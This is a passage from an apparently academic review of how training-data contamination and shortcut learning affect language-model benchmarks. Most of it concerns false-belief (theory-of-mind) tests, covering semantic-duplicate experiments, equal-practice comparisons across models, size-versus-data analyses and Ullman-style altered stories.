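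*Centaur* (2024) reports a more systematic check for memorisation of Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments. A model that has memorised a text can predict each later word with near certainty after seeing only the first few. The researchers measured how quickly this happened in each experiment's instructions and found no sign of memorisation. But Yang and colleagues warn that completing a test item doesn't prove that a model trained on it, and that a model trained on a reworded version won't complete the original. A clean result on this check is therefore only weak evidence that the training data contained no semantic duplicates.

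Searching Olmo 3's corpus for false-belief stories would be feasible. Computing the embeddings for 260 gigabytes took Spiesberger and colleagues about two days on eight graphics processors. Deciding which stories count as duplicates would be harder. If learning to solve one story about a moved object is enough to solve another, nearly every such story is a semantic duplicate of the Maxi story. But if a model learns from them only to name the first hiding place, they are duplicates of the standard version and not of a version in which Maxi watches the move through the window.

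### Training on half of a benchmark

An audit of training data shows only what a model could have learned from. To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 further training on duplicates of one half, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves. Its score would rise only on the duplicated half if it had just memorised answers, but on both halves if it had learned something about the type of problem.

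They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a similar field, to see whether the improvement extended beyond the original benchmark. They call it shallow generalization when gains reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Finally, they trained separate copies of the model on the passages in the corpus that were closest in meaning to the test items without being duplicates, to check whether text about the same topic would have the same effect.

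Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, the researchers used the 250 murder mysteries in a third benchmark, MuSR. These are long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is the murderer. A program writes each story from a tree of facts about means, motive and opportunity. To make semantic duplicates, the researchers either wrote a new story from the same tree or changed branches that didn't affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges where the researchers tried several kinds of duplicate or several sources of similar text.

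| Benchmark (control) | Further training on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Similar text | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
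| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Duplicates affected the three benchmarks differently. On MuSR, every kind of duplicate added about 20 points, and the model did as well on mysteries it had not seen as on those it had. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped but semantic ones did not, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by more than eight points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles differed too much from the originals. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped almost entirely with the seen half, as expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped with both halves and with HumanEval, so that gain was not just memorisation. However,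 each MBPP figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a seven-point rise on the unseen half could be partly chance.

Accuracy on the unseen half of the MuSR mysteries rose just as much, although no training story duplicated any of them. The model must have benefited from practice at murder mysteries of this kind, or from copying how Claude, which scores about 92% on them, works through one. Training on freshly generated mysteries with entirely new facts would presumably have helped as well. A developer could remove every duplicate of every test item and still get most of this gain by training on the same sort of story.

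The similar-text check doesn't rule this out. Olmo 3's corpus contained nothing like MuSR, and even the closest passages had a cosine similarity (the measure of closeness between two embeddings) of at most about 0.4. The check therefore shows that loosely related text doesn't help, but it didn't test whether different murder mysteries do. The results on the unseen half show that they do.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are weak. TrueDetective is so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, and a model near chance may show no gain even if its reasoning has improved. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so better logic might not raise its score. The flat control scores are therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing more general. In addition, about half of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles had been in Olmo 3's earlier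 training data.

### The effect at a realistic rate

Training on duplicates of half a benchmark exposes a model to a higher concentration of them than ordinary training data would. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a natural concentration from the MBPP search, where about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were semantic duplicates. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4 duplicates of a given test item in every 10,000 training examples. They then trained three base models (pretrained only) on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. In a third, they used exact duplicates instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data. Guessing would score 50%.

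| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence is stronger for the Qwen models, which already showed a gain after five passes. Olmo 3 showed none by then, and half of the later gap between its runs with and without duplicates arose because the run without them fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. With exact duplicates, the Qwen models scored 99–100% on the mysteries they had seen and still improved on the others, so memorising some items didn't prevent them from learning about that type of problem.

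The rate is less natural than its name suggests, because it comes from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, while the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries were as common in training data as simple Python exercises. Because each of the 125 mysteries had four duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples.

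The researchers added the duplicates in a short final round of training, whereas most retellings of the Maxi story are scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text, with much more training to follow. Spiesberger and colleagues note that contamination may work differently during pretraining. The effect could be smaller because later training overwrites it, or larger because closed corpora hold more duplicates, especially now that developers rephrase documents to get more training text.

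### Giving every model the same practice

If practice on a type of question raises scores, some models may outscore others only because they have had more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test in choosing training data, such as adding question-and-answer examples to pretraining. They don't regard it as cheating, since it involves no test items.

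They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. They fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is a model's accuracy, C the computing power used in pretraining, c the level at which scores start to rise above chance, α how quickly they rise after that, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

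Then they trained all 56 models on the same practice material before testing them again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero, because the older models gained a great deal from the practice and the newer ones little. When the researchers gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, those copies led the rest by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much like the newer models' original lead.

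These results show that practice could account for the newer models' lead, but equal scores after 600,000 maths problems don't prove that it did. So much practice might also close a gap that arose in another way, such as from better mathematical text in pretraining. The evidence is more direct for MMLU, where the newer models led because they were better at answering with a letter, not because they knew more. The standard version lists four options and asks for a letter. The "cloze" version leaves out the list, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models led by 6.8 points on the standard version and 0.8 on the cloze version. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze version, they had almost no lead, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote these benchmarks as lettered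 multiple choice.

Practice with a test's format raises the pass rate of models that know the answer. The toy model left this out, because it assumed that a system with the mechanism passes any reasonable test at a steady, high rate. Before practice, Pythia, an older family of models, scored no better than chance on lettered MMLU at any size, although scores after practice showed that larger Pythia models knew more. Such models fail whether or not they know the answer, so we can't infer from a failure what they know. Practice with the format can therefore make a test more diagnostic, but practice on the substance of the questions can make it less so by teaching a model without the mechanism how to pass.

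After equal practice, the benchmarks still ranked models, and computing power explained the differences in their scores better than before, accounting for nearly all of them. Apparent jumps in ability also shrank. Older models' MMLU scores had stayed at chance up to about the size of Pythia 6.9B, but after 64,000 practice questions they began to climb at about the size of Pythia 410M. The original jump therefore largely reflected models learning to handle the format rather than gaining a new ability.

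Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend routinely giving models equal practice before comparing them. This works well for that purpose, but it is less useful for supporting a claim about a mechanism, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut from the practice.

### Fine-tuning on false-belief stories

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a training experiment on theory of mind in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories out of actions such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone a fact in private or secretly watching. After each action it updates a record of where everything is and what each character believes, so it can work out the correct answers without a language model. It then searches for sequences of actions that lead a chosen model to answer questions incorrectly. On the hardest sets, GPT-4o answered as few as 9% of the questions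 correctly and Llama 3.1 70B none.

They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 79,700 questions about such stories and tested it on five existing benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in the style of the Sally-Anne test. It rose from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, a successor to ToMi with longer chains of beliefs about other people's beliefs. The gains were small on BigToM (75% to 81%) and OpenToM (0.39 to 0.46 out of 1), and the FANToM score stayed close to zero. The researchers think this is because FANToM's items can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training stories had at most 300.

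The 27-point gain could have come from learning to track beliefs or from learning how stories made from these actions work. Sclar and colleagues describe their stories as a "conceptual superset" of earlier tests. Spiesberger and colleagues define semantic duplicates to include training tasks that have the test task as a special case, so this was deliberate soft contamination. The results also resemble shallow generalization, since the gains were large on the two benchmarks built from the same kinds of action and small on benchmarks built differently.

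Some evidence supports the more generous reading. The trained model kept performing well on stories with more people and more actions than any it had trained on, which rules out memorised answers. When the researchers varied the share of training stories in which characters' beliefs differed, they found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. If the model had only been getting used to the style of the stories, training on any of them should have helped. However, a rule such as "ignore whatever happens after the character leaves" would also be easier to learn from stories in which characters miss events, and it would carry over to longer stories.

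This experiment also gives a reason to doubt that models learn belief tracking very efficiently from ordinary text. When Sclar and colleagues generated stories at random from ToMi's basic actions, at least 78% contained no difference in beliefs, so a model could answer every question about them by following the facts alone. They suspect that much ordinary training text, such as news reporting, is similar. If so, a large corpus could contain many false-belief tests with answers and relatively few other passages where keeping track of who knows what helps a model.

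New stories from the same generator couldn't show which of the two readings is correct, because a model with either skill would pass them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) likewise warns of a type of contamination that researchers can't fix just by writing new items.

### Training from scratch on a known corpus

Fine-tuning experiments start from models already trained on a large part of the internet, so nobody can be sure what the new training added. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial text. The study concerns a rule that children learn early. They learn not only that balls are round and blocks are square, but that the names of objects generally go with shape. A child who knows this can see one example of a new object and apply its name to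 others of the same shape.

The training text consisted of sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which *mundi* is a shape, *zeppo* a colour and *frell* a texture. Each noun always appeared with the same shape word, while the colours and textures varied. Cacioli trained models of three sizes on eight versions of this text, with five random variations of each, making 120 runs planned in advance. Models in the main condition always chose the correct one of two shape words for nouns from the training text. For nouns absent from that text, they chose correctly 50–52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cacioli concludes that the models could retrieve examples but had not learned the higher-order rule.

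The test with new nouns doesn't support that conclusion. It offers two shape words for a noun that wasn't in the model's training text, and nothing in that text or the question indicates which is correct. A child who understood the rule would know that the new noun goes with a particular shape but would have to guess which one. Learners with and without the rule would both score 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result.

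A smaller follow-up by Cacioli came closer to testing the rule. It gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing". A learner with the rule should then expect another zull to be *sallo*, but should not expect this of a different new noun. The correct shape word moved up the models' ranking of possible next words, from an average position of 5.65 to 4.28. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different noun. The example had raised the shape word's ranking in general, without linking the word to the zull.

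In another version of the text, some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, and these nouns appeared in their own sentence patterns. The models chose the right texture word 98–100% of the time when given the full pattern, but 14–24% of the time when given only the noun. They had been relying on the sentence pattern and hardly at all on the noun.

The models were tiny, with at most 25.6 million parameters, and Cacioli points out that such repetitive text may itself have encouraged the shortcut. The new nouns also never occurred in training, so the models' internal representations of them were almost identical. A model that can't distinguish a zull from any other new word can't apply a rule about zulls, even if it has learned one. Cacioli confirmed the cause by giving the new nouns the embeddings of familiar ones, which made their representations distinct. The follow-up result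 may therefore reflect a failure to recognise new words as much as a missing rule. Because the whole corpus is known and easy to change, a further study could separate the two explanations by adding training sentences that use the new nouns without mentioning shape, then repeating the test with a single example.

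## Comparisons across models of different size and training

Training experiments change a model's training data and measure the effect. A cheaper approach is to give one test to many existing models and see which of their properties correlate with high scores. If scores on false-belief stories depend on how much text a model has trained on, models with larger training corpora should do better. Researchers can check this because many developers let anyone download their models and publish each model's size and amount of training text.

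### One set of stories, 41 models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 downloadable models from five families. A family is a group of models that one developer releases together, usually in several sizes. The researchers used 192 passages from a 2023 study. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

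The passages are 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge". Half end with what David thinks, and half with what he does ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The versions also vary which place the text mentions first and which it mentions last. A model that always names the first hiding place therefore scores 50%. This design rules out the simplest shortcuts, but a model could still learn to answer "fridge" whenever the passage says that David "watches".

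Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that the probabilities they gave the two places differed reliably depending on whether he had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, while 613 people who each read one passage averaged 82.7%. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%. The study didn't include closed models such as GPT and Claude, so it doesn't show how well the leading models would do.

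### Size predicted accuracy and training data did not

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its number of training tokens and whether it had been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). Together these explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect, with accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

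The results from 41 models in five families are weaker evidence than they first appear against the argument that growing training corpora weaken behavioural tests. Models in the same family have often trained on similar amounts of text, so the sample offers far fewer than 41 independent comparisons of training volume. Newer families also tend to have both larger models and more data, which makes the effects of size and data hard to separate.

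The number of tokens is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose that one document in ten million retells the standard false-belief story, a hundred times the rate in the toy model. Pythia, the family in the sample with the least training data, trained on 299 billion tokens, or about 300 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Its training data would include about 30 retellings. Coverage would then be almost complete, and a corpus ten times as large could hardly increase it. Models could still differ in how much they learned from the retellings. Larger models tend to learn more from the same text, so some of the effect of size could come from learning more from the retellings.

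A better way to isolate the effect of training data is to test the same model at different points in its training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) did this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using the same passages to test copies of Pythia and OLMo 2 models that the developers had saved during training. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, including one with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, made little progress in 4 trillion tokens. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in pretraining. More text therefore helps if the model is large enough, but these results don't show whether the larger models were learning to track beliefs or learning how such stories usually end.

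### Whether word probabilities account for people's answers

Trott and colleagues also used the models to test whether people answer false-belief questions correctly just because they have absorbed which words tend to follow which. If so, a language model's word probabilities should predict people's answers, and knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction.

For each of the 41 models, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted which place each participant would name. It used the model's relative probabilities for the two places, the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the passage mentioned the places. They then added whether the character had seen the move. This greatly improved the prediction for every model, so none of them fully accounted for how the character's having seen the move affected people's answers. The best model's probabilities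 explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

Trott and colleagues conclude that human reasoning about beliefs may well depend on more than language statistics. That conclusion depends on what the tested models had learned from text, and a better language model might account for more of the effect. The test also can't show how the models reach their answers, since a model that tracked beliefs unreliably would also fail to match people.

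The verb in the passage's last sentence gave a different result. Both people and models named the original hiding place more often when the passage said that David "thinks" the wine is somewhere than when it said that he goes to get it. The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models, so language statistics could explain it. Writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right.

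### Larger models also lean more on the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 models. Larger models did better overall, but only because they improved on passages where the character had a false belief. They did worse on passages where the character had seen the object being moved. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. Each figure is based on 48 passages, and the last row averages the four above it.

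| Character saw the move | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| No | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| Yes | "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Yes | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Average | | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

Accuracy on standard false-belief stories ending in "thinks" rises from 29% to 98% with the largest model. But when David has watched the wine go into the fridge and the passage says "David thinks", the same model wrongly chooses the garage about two times in three. A researcher who used only the false-belief stories would miss this error and might conclude that the model had mastered the task.

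The table also shows that larger OLMo 2 models are generally more sensitive to what the character saw. The measure is how much more often a model names the original place when he missed the move than when he saw it. From the smallest model to the largest, the difference is 2, 4, 44 and 58 percentage points for passages ending in "goes to get", and 4, 25, 13 and 33 for passages ending in "thinks". The 13B and 32B models are also much more inclined than the smaller ones to name the original place after "thinks", whatever he knows. Both this inclination and the greater sensitivity raise the score on a standard false-belief story.

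Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotyped responses to words about mental states, and that these responses can help or interfere with reasoning about beliefs. They checked whether "thinks" has this effect by intervening inside one model, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. They recorded how its internal activity differed between matching passages with and without "thinks", then added that difference while the model read passages ending in "goes to get". Accuracy rose when the character had not seen the object moved and fell when he had, as it did when the passage contained "thinks".

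Instruction tuning made the models less dependent on the word "thinks" for recognising a false belief, while further training for step-by-step reasoning made them more dependent on it. The second result may be unfair to the reasoning models, because the researchers scored only the probabilities of the possible endings, so these models could not write out their reasoning first, as they normally would.

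Rivière and colleagues found a similar weakness by asking about Marta, who moved the wine and always knows where it is. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B tended to choose the garage. It was also more likely to choose the garage when David had a false belief, although the question wasn't about him. The model learned to give the object's location at the start and end of a story before it improved on the belief questions, as one would expect if it were learning to track beliefs. Yet it often failed to identify who had put the object in its original location, which is needed to work out what each character knows.

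The models could have produced these results without having seen the passages themselves. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no exact copies in the later-stage training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and no sign of the passages in the most likely pretraining sources. They acknowledge, however, that the passages closely follow the format of the Sally-Anne test, so retellings of that test could still have helped the models.

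### Thirteen tasks and 54 models

Larger models tended to score higher across a range of psychology experiments in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), but their results were not consistently closer to people's. *CogBattery* gave 54 downloadable models text versions of 13 kinds of experiment and compared the results with published human data. Much of the variation in scores lay along one broad dimension, which correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size.

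On false-belief stories, the models overall were 21 percentage points less accurate than people, but the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters were only 8 points less accurate. The gap also shrank in the Stroop task, which asks for a colour label despite a conflicting colour word. Conflict raised the models' overall error rate by 32 points more than it raised people's, but by only 4 points more in the nine large models. In the 2-back task, which asks whether each letter matches the one two places earlier, the models overall wrongly reported a match for ordinary letters 26 points more often than people did, and the nine large models did so 35 points more often. Nine models are too few to show that this problem gets worse with size.

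Differences between how models and people behave are weak evidence about mechanisms, however, because a model could track beliefs well without making any of the mistakes that people make. Some tasks also change when they are presented as text. In the 2-back task, for example, earlier letters stay visible, so models don't have to hold them in memory as people do.

*CogBattery* provides more direct evidence on whether its tasks measure the abilities they are named after. Hou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups, including working memory and social reasoning. If the tasks in a group draw on the same ability, a model's scores on some of them should help predict its score on another, beyond what its general level predicts. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could have been chance, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.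 Cronbach and Meehl would have expected tests of one construct to correlate more closely. The result gives little reason to describe the models' scores in terms of these abilities, though it doesn't show that the models lack them. Hou and colleagues also didn't test for contamination, so they can't say how much of the general dimension comes from familiarity with the tasks.

### Separating size from ability

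When nearly every score rises with model size, a statistical summary of the scores may measure little except size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to avoid this by combining two existing methods. The first, latent-factor models from psychology, treats test scores as the product of a few hidden abilities plus errors specific to each test, but does not account for the size of the language model. The second, scaling laws from computer science, predicts scores from size. A more recent version, observational scaling laws, predicts a new score from a summary of a model's other scores, but does not account for errors specific to each test.

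Kearns's structured capabilities model has two parts:

x = Lf + e

f = w log n + u

Here x is the list of one language model's test scores, f is its hidden abilities and n is its number of parameters. L is how strongly each test depends on each ability, and w is how quickly each ability grows with size. The term e is the errors specific to each test, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Scores usually rise with size along an S-shaped curve, from guessing to near perfection, so Kearns also transformed them to allow for this.

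Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each set, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 sets, used the lowest 80% of scores to learn how those abilities related to scores on the set, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone.

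A model's other scores are clearly much more informative than its size alone. The structured model's advantage over observational scaling laws is less certain. It was not statistically significant, the model did better on only 12 of the 19 sets, and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single set.

The comparison with latent-factor models is also mixed. Including size gave better results on two standard measures that penalise complexity, but slightly worse ones on measures of fit alone. An ordinary latent-factor model yields one dominant ability, which accounts for 72% of the variation that the tests share, while the structured model divides most of that variation between two abilities, with 41% and 36%. Kearns takes this to show that the dominant ability was really size. But a latent-factor model that used the S-shaped curve and left out size gave almost the same division, 41%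 and 37%, so it was apparently the curve that removed the dominant ability.

The equations' main limitation in dealing with contaminated tests is that they include the number of parameters but nothing about the training data. If some models have had more training on BIG-Bench Hard puzzles than others, the resulting advantage is included in u and looks like ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on a type of question can give some models this kind of lead over others. Kearns doesn't claim that the estimated abilities cause the scores.

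### What would separate a growing mechanism from growing coverage

The toy model shows why comparing average scores can't settle the matter. Suppose that a share q of models of a given size have the mechanism, and that the others know the shortcut with probability c. With h and g as before, the average pass rate is

qh + (1 − q)[g + (h − g)c] = g + (h − g)[1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)].

If models that have the mechanism or know a shortcut pass a test 95% of the time, and all other models pass 10% of the time, swapping the share that have the mechanism with the share that know the shortcut leaves the average pass rate unchanged. An average of 70% could mean that 71% of the models have the mechanism and none know the shortcut, or that 71% know the shortcut and none have the mechanism. Testing more models would measure the pass rate more precisely without showing which is true.

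To separate them, researchers need a result that depends differently on q and c. One option is an item on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Scores on it should rise as more models acquire the mechanism and fall as more learn the shortcut. The passages in which David sees the move and the text says "David thinks" are close to such an item. OLMo 2's accuracy on them fell from 75% to 35% between the smallest and largest models, so at least part of its improvement on the standard stories probably came from a learned response to the wording.

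Researchers can also look for links between abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) sets out a test of whether a model's accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks predicts its understanding of implied meaning better than its general language ability does. Such a link would be more informative than a rising score, although training data that covers both kinds of task could also produce it.

Evidence from inside a model is harder to explain by familiarity with one type of story. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that very similar sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words, matter for tasks about beliefs, photographs and computer code. A shortcut specific to false-belief stories would have no obvious use in the code task. If the same heads also accounted for the improvement from smaller to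 larger models, that would be evidence that the mechanism itself develops as models get larger.

The most direct test would vary only whether the training data include the test's format. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining models on data without the standard false-belief format. Researchers could train models of several sizes on such a corpus, and train matching models on an equally large corpus that still contained stories in that format. If accuracy rose with size just as steeply without the stories, the models must have learned what they needed from other text. If the rise disappeared, it had depended on the stories. The filter used to remove the stories would have to recognise retellings by their meaning.

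## Experiments that alter familiar test items

Training matched models with and without the standard stories would be expensive, and outsiders can't do it for closed models such as GPT and Claude. Altering the test is much cheaper. A researcher changes a detail that a shortcut relies on but keeps what the mechanism needs, so that the two lead to different answers. For example, if Maxi's mother moves the chocolate from one glass jar to another while he is out, Maxi can see where it is as soon as he walks in. A system that tracks what he knows should name the new jar, while a system that always names the first hiding place will name the old one.

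Altering a familiar test story may also make it harder to follow, which would lower the score of even a system that does track beliefs. Researchers therefore need to give both versions to people and compare how much accuracy drops for people and for the model. If the model's accuracy drops sharply while people's barely changes, the model was probably relying on something the alteration removed.

Because of this added difficulty, failing an altered item is strong evidence against a mechanism only if systems that have it would usually pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a system using the shortcut passes the altered story 5% of the time and a system that tracks beliefs passes it 70% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 14 in favour of belief tracking, and a failure lowers the probability of belief tracking from 50% to 24%. If the new details are so hard that the belief-tracking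 system passes only 20% of the time, a pass still has a ratio of 4, but a failure lowers the probability only from 50% to 46%.

### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes

The best-known dispute of this kind began with *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023), which gave 40 false-belief stories to a series of OpenAI models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. Some stories were about a moved object, like Maxi's chocolate, and others were about a misleading label. In one of the label stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate.

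Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four changes each to the popcorn story and a story about a cat. In the cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the usual answer when asked what the character believes. Each change is meant to make that answer wrong.

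| Story | Change | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| | Sam cannot read | 98% |
| | A friend she believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | 94% |
| | The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
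| | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer whether or not the character had a way of knowing the truth. But the exact wording also mattered. When the story with the transparent bag ended by saying that Sam was delighted and loved eating what she had found, "popcorn" was the likelier answer, at 58%. Ullman first reported the opposite result, then traced the error to an extra space between two sentences, which had made "chocolate" more likely.

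Another weakness of the altered cat stories is that most of them still say John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. Ullman meant John to find out by looking or from Mark's call, but a reader could take that statement as a hint that he still doesn't know.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the general method. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. The comparison with multiplication is also imperfect, because 213 × 261 requires only multiplication, while the transparent bag story requires some knowledge of what people can see through plastic.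 Kosinski suggested that GPT-3.5 might have lacked that knowledge rather than the ability being tested.

### Larger sets of altered stories

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) addressed the objection about sample size by writing up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, following Ullman's changes. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the other person. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

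An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two changes. Guessing between two places would give about 50%, so it may not have understood the altered stories much better than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 was consistently wrong, as we would expect if it had learned the standard answer more firmly. The true-belief passages in the OLMo 2 comparison showed a similar pattern, with larger models doing better on the standard story and worse on a version with the opposite answer.

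GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did poorly with transparent containers in the stories about misleading labels, each giving the right answer only 18.8% of the time in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure, along with a result of about 20% from repeating the experiment.

Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models relied on shallow heuristics and that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. The set contained only 73 stories about moved objects, including both the original version and four altered versions, and the researchers didn't test people on the altered stories. If one failure were enough, any person who got a single story wrong would also lack theory of mind in general.

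Kosinski made his own test stricter in a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which adds three control stories to each false-belief story. In the controls, the character knows the truth, for instance because Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label. Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, which in Sam's case swaps popcorn and chocolate. A model solves a task only if it correctly answers two questions about each of the eight stories, 16 in total.

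Under these rules, GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% with revised wording, and to 20% with the control stories. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%; it solved 90% of the tasks about labels and 60% of those about moved objects. Always answering as if the character were wrong would fail every control, so GPT-4 must have been using other information in the story. Kosinski compares its 75% with the performance of six-year-olds, but the children in the earlier studies didn't have to give 16 correct answers to pass.

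### Why transparent containers were so hard

GPT-4 usually gave the right answer when Sam opened the bag and looked inside, but usually the wrong one when the bag was transparent, even though she could see the popcorn in both stories. To find out why, Pi and colleagues added one piece of information at a time to 14 of the stories with transparent containers. They ran each version 20 times and recorded how often the models were right.

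| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

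Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the word itself was the obstacle. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

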